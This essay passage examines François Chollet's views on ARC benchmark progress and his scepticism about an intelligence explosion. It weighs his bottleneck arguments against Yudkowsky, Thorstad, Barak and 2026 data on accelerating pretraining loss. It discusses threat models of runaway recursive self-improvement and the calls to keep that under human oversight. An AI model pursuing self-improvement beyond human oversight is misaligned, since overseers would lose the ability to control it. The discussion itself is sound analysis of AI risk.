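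### Did reasoning models prove him wrong?

Chollet can point out that the kind of deep learning he criticised did get stuck on ARC. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models got much better at most things but gained only five percentage points on his puzzles. Scores rose when systems started to work at length on each new puzzle, by reasoning, revising or retraining. In his December 2024 post on o3, Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, which act as programs written in ordinary language. If so, o3 was a form of program synthesis guided by deep learning, much as he had recommended.

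There is some support for this. Astra kept notes on the games in a compact code of its own, including logical rules for how objects behave. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. They are closer to a sorting program made of two nested loops than to a table of sorted lists.

But Chollet had expected the explicit part to come from a separate method, such as a search over programs, or from engineers. Instead, a neural network that OpenAI had trained by gradient descent learned to write and follow rules by itself. Separate symbolic methods still help small systems. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles without a neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the winning network of 2025, its program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.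 The network alone scored 24%, and the best models score much higher than either.

Another defence of Chollet is that the companies may have trained their models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer far from the training data, which would be dense sampling again. Chollet wrote in February 2026, in a post quoted in intenex's forum thread, that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would "go up fast" if big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2". When Poetiq reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, above the human average of 60%, one observer similarly objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real problems, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq said the model had received no special training.

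Chollet said in 2020 that GPT-3's apparent reasoning was "basically just reproducing patterns" from its training data and would break down in a new situation. Mathematics is a better test of this than puzzle scores, because outsiders don't know what the companies trained on. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That autumn the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Neither proof was in any training data. Most mathematicians recombine known techniques, so even if the models did only that, "reproducing patterns" would not describe a limitation.

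Mathematics suits these systems unusually well, since a proof is either right or wrong and software can often check it. The ARC games also have definite goals. Neither result shows how well the models would handle something new in work where nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Chollet's doubts are still reasonable for that kind of work, but this is a much narrower claim than the one he made about GPT-3.

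### How Chollet changed his mind

Chollet was at his most dismissive in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI [artificial general intelligence] by five to 10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their research, and that language models were drawing attention away from everything else. (The quote can look more recent than it is because Afifi-Sabet made it the quote of the day in October 2026.) Chollet also doubted that language models alone would solve ARC, but said this was an empirical question.

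Six months later he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He did not take back what he had said about earlier models. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He put his hopes in systems that build a library of reusable abstractions as they solve problems, an approach The Decoder attributes to his company Ndea.

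By early 2026, Chollet no longer expected his tests to remain unsolved for long. In February he guessed that AI would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and it took about seven months. After Astra mastered it, Chollet helped review ARC Prize's report, which called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the games are small and closed and their rules never change at random. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

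## Why did Chollet doubt an intelligence explosion, and which dangers did Chollet see instead?

Chollet doubts an intelligence explosion partly because he thinks intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so a better brain alone won't achieve much. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. In the 2017 essay, which MIRI quotes at length, he compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

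Chollet's evidence is that very intelligent people mostly don't do anything extraordinary. He told Fridman that many people today are probably as gifted as Einstein, but they are like Einstein when he was a patent clerk. Einstein became famous because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. If a lack of intelligence were what held people back, he adds in the essay, those with the highest IQs would be solving problems thought unsolvable and taking over the world.

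Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to this: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself objects that humans differ very little from one another. They all have the same kind of brain, and nobody's is 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. The fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that no human could walk on the Moon.

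His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it was far better than any person. No human could reinvent the game's strategy alone and then beat the world's best players, so machines are not bound by the limits of human talent. This is a good answer to the argument about Einstein, but it is weaker against Chollet's wider case. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, and Chollet told Fridman that rapid growth in a single narrow field was "probably possible to some extent".

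### Can one AI outdo a civilisation?

Chollet also thinks that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in notes, books, computers, language and other people. Civilisation depends on all of these and solves problems that no individual could. He concludes in the essay that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than a single human to build a better one.

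Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, the capacity of an individual mind, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and everything else available. Human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. They expect machines to overtake human techne gradually, because people's techne already varies so much.

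Yudkowsky replies that groups of people are less powerful than they look. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves on an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. People exchange ideas slowly and often disagree, and every child has to start learning from nothing. An AI could copy what it has learned and work directly with its own computing tools.

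Chollet's comparison also assumes there is only one AI. A company could run thousands of copies, and Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between a hundred AI agents and one if they pursue a goal coherently. The copies would still need chips and electricity from the rest of the economy, at least at first. Chollet is therefore right that they would not start in isolation, but his argument depends on how much this would slow them down.

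### The bottleneck argument

Chollet told Fridman that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Chollet argued that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and has an engine that adds acceleration in proportion to that measurement. On Earth, air resistance would hold the device to some top speed. Without air, it would eventually reach another limit, such as the speed of light.

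The device shows that growth has to stop, but not that it stops early. The speed of light is a limit, for example, but a very high one, at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming that anything with a limit is safe "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a flame-resistant jumpsuit still wouldn't protect anyone from it.

Yudkowsky also objects to the essay's claim that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". He points out that world GDP has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks, such as limits on the supply of wheat. This refutes the claim as Chollet wrote it, but exponential growth can be far slower than an intelligence explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than 230 years to grow a thousandfold.

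Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend a lot of time waiting for experiments.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) explains the arithmetic behind such limits in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if 10 minutes of a 100-minute job can't be shortened, the job will always take at least 10 minutes. By this arithmetic, Yudkowsky's guess of 50 means that about 2% of AI research can't be sped up. Nobody knows the true share. But even if it were a tenth, ten years of AI research could fit into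 one, so even real bottlenecks can allow very fast change.

### How much friction would it take?

The outcome depends on how much each gain in ability helps to produce the next, and a toy equation shows how sensitive it is to this. Let *A* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let it improve at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*. The exponent *p* is the strength of the feedback that remains after all the friction.

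| *p* | What doubling ability does to the speed of improvement | Ability at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 11 |
| 0.5 | Makes it 1.4 times as fast | 36 |
| 1 | Makes it twice as fast | About 22,000 |
| 2 | Makes it four times as fast | Already infinite at *t* = 1 |

This is only an illustration. The units are arbitrary, nothing real becomes infinite, and *p* could change as ability grows. But the table shows that friction alone is not enough for Chollet's argument, because progress is linear only if friction cancels the feedback completely. With *p* at 0.5, there is a good deal of friction and improvement still speeds up.

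People who predict an explosion have to make strong assumptions too. Thorstad notes that they usually assume growth even faster than exponential, like the bottom row of the table. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad argues that such claims need very good evidence, because the growth would have to continue until machines were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Fast growth often levels off before that. A model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

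Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as anglers catch the easiest fish in a pond first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad says the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to AIs wouldn't remove it. That seems right, but AI might make up for it by doing far more research. This matters a great deal for Chollet's main piece of evidence.

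### Does science progress in a straight line?

That evidence is science, which Chollet regards as an existing superhuman system that improves itself, because it leads to technology, such as computers and the internet, that speeds up further science. Yet he told Fridman that science consumes exponentially growing resources and produces only linear progress. Each generation of researchers has more to learn and more colleagues to coordinate with. Its experiments also cost more, because earlier scientists have already done the cheap ones. The number of papers grows exponentially, but Chollet sees this as a measure of effort rather than results.

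For the results, he cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Nielsen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, published a survey in *The Atlantic* in November 2018. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field, such as the neutron and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers judged 1,370 pairs, according to Nanopolitan (2018), a blog that quotes the article. Each decade's score was the chance that a discovery from that decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

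The survey's results varied more by field than Chollet remembered. He described experts rating the major discoveries of the past 100 to 150 years, with a flat graph in every field. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists preferred the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s and saw a broad decline afterwards. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), explain that the survey excluded discoveries made after the 1980s because only three of them had won a prize by the time it was done.

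The survey can't show that progress is linear, either. A scientist who prefers one discovery to another might think it 10% more important or ten times as important. The Nobel committees also award about the same number of prizes each year, however much scientists discover. The survey does support the more modest claim that the best discoveries did not keep getting more important, even though the number of scientists rose enormously.

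Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give better evidence about effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and their findings match the friction Chollet describes. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Doubling computer chip density took 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

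But all that effort produced exponential rather than linear growth in chip density, which doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues count each idea as a percentage improvement, so in their terms a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Whether progress looks linear depends partly on how it is measured. This also affects Thorstad's observation that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. On the standard Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten.

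Science needed universities and companies to train and pay more researchers, but an AI that does its own research could add research effort simply by improving. If effort rises in proportion to ability, the growth rate increases as long as each 1% gain in ability lowers research productivity by less than 1%. Chips would easily meet this condition, because density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8%, or roughly 0.2% for every 1% gain in density. The US economy would not, because research productivity fell by about 5% a year, faster than technology improved.

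Nobody knows whether AI is more like chips or more like the economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a model in which the feedback is strong enough that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months without additional computing power. The main obstacles it considers are a lack of computing power for experiments and the months it can take to train each new system. It finds plausible ways around both, but these are untested.

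Chollet also suspected that scientific progress is linear because the scientific community expects it to be and adjusts its spending to maintain that pace. If people invest less, easy discoveries become available and someone steps in to make them. This may well be true of science, but it weakens his comparison because it depends on how people fund research. AI companies that are trying to beat each other have no reason to settle for a steady pace.

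In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak is more sympathetic to Chollet than Yudkowsky is. Barak agrees that influential people rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone, and he dislikes treating computer systems as a new species. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because researchers use its products to make further progress. He says that simulating even average people would speed up discovery if the simulations were numerous and fast enough. Yudkowsky does broadly agree with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single AI to have that problem.

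### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on its own progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). The data give the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

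The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. This sudden acceleration doesn't fit Chollet's picture of steady linear progress.

The data don't show what caused the change. OpenAI may have used more chips, found better methods, or had a lot of help from its own AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. This suggests that progress doesn't come just from spending exponentially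 more on training, but it doesn't show how many of the better algorithms came from AI. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so one of Forethought's obstacles remains.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has noted no such break in the trends of two broad indexes of AI capability. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If that is right, prediction improved much faster while something else held back the finished models, which is the kind of bottleneck Chollet had in mind.

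These bottlenecks have not stopped progress, however. On all but one of the measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared freely downloadable models with the same pretraining loss. Newer models were still more capable, though capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models, but the result suggests that progress would continue more slowly if one important ingredient stopped improving.

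Nine months of faster progress could still be a one-off jump, and is certainly not the runaway growth in the table's bottom row. But the people who build these systems take the possibility of runaway growth seriously. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and proposed that companies agree on levels of loss they won't pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

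### The dangers Chollet saw instead

In 2019 Chollet was more worried about what AI could already do than about an intelligence explosion. He told Fridman that whoever controls a social media feed can observe people's reactions, predict what would change their minds, and show it to them. The controller can show someone's post to people who will agree with it, or to people who will attack it, depending on whether the controller likes the opinion. Across whole populations, this would be mass manipulation. Even without such a plan, algorithms that maximise engagement favour fake news, because it can be as outrageous as its writers like.

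Chollet didn't want companies to steer people, even with good intentions. He wanted users to choose the algorithm's objective, such as learning about a topic as quickly as possible, but admitted this was "probably never going to happen". He was also concerned about algorithmic bias, and about how little supervision there was when people handed decisions to software.

Chollet thought the singularity, the moment when runaway AI transforms the world, was appealing because it resembles religious myths of an apocalypse followed by paradise. That may explain why some people believe in it, but it doesn't make Good's argument about machines that design better machines any weaker. When Fridman asked about existential threats, Chollet declined to make long-term predictions and said that nobody could yet see what dangers AI would pose in 50 or 100 years.
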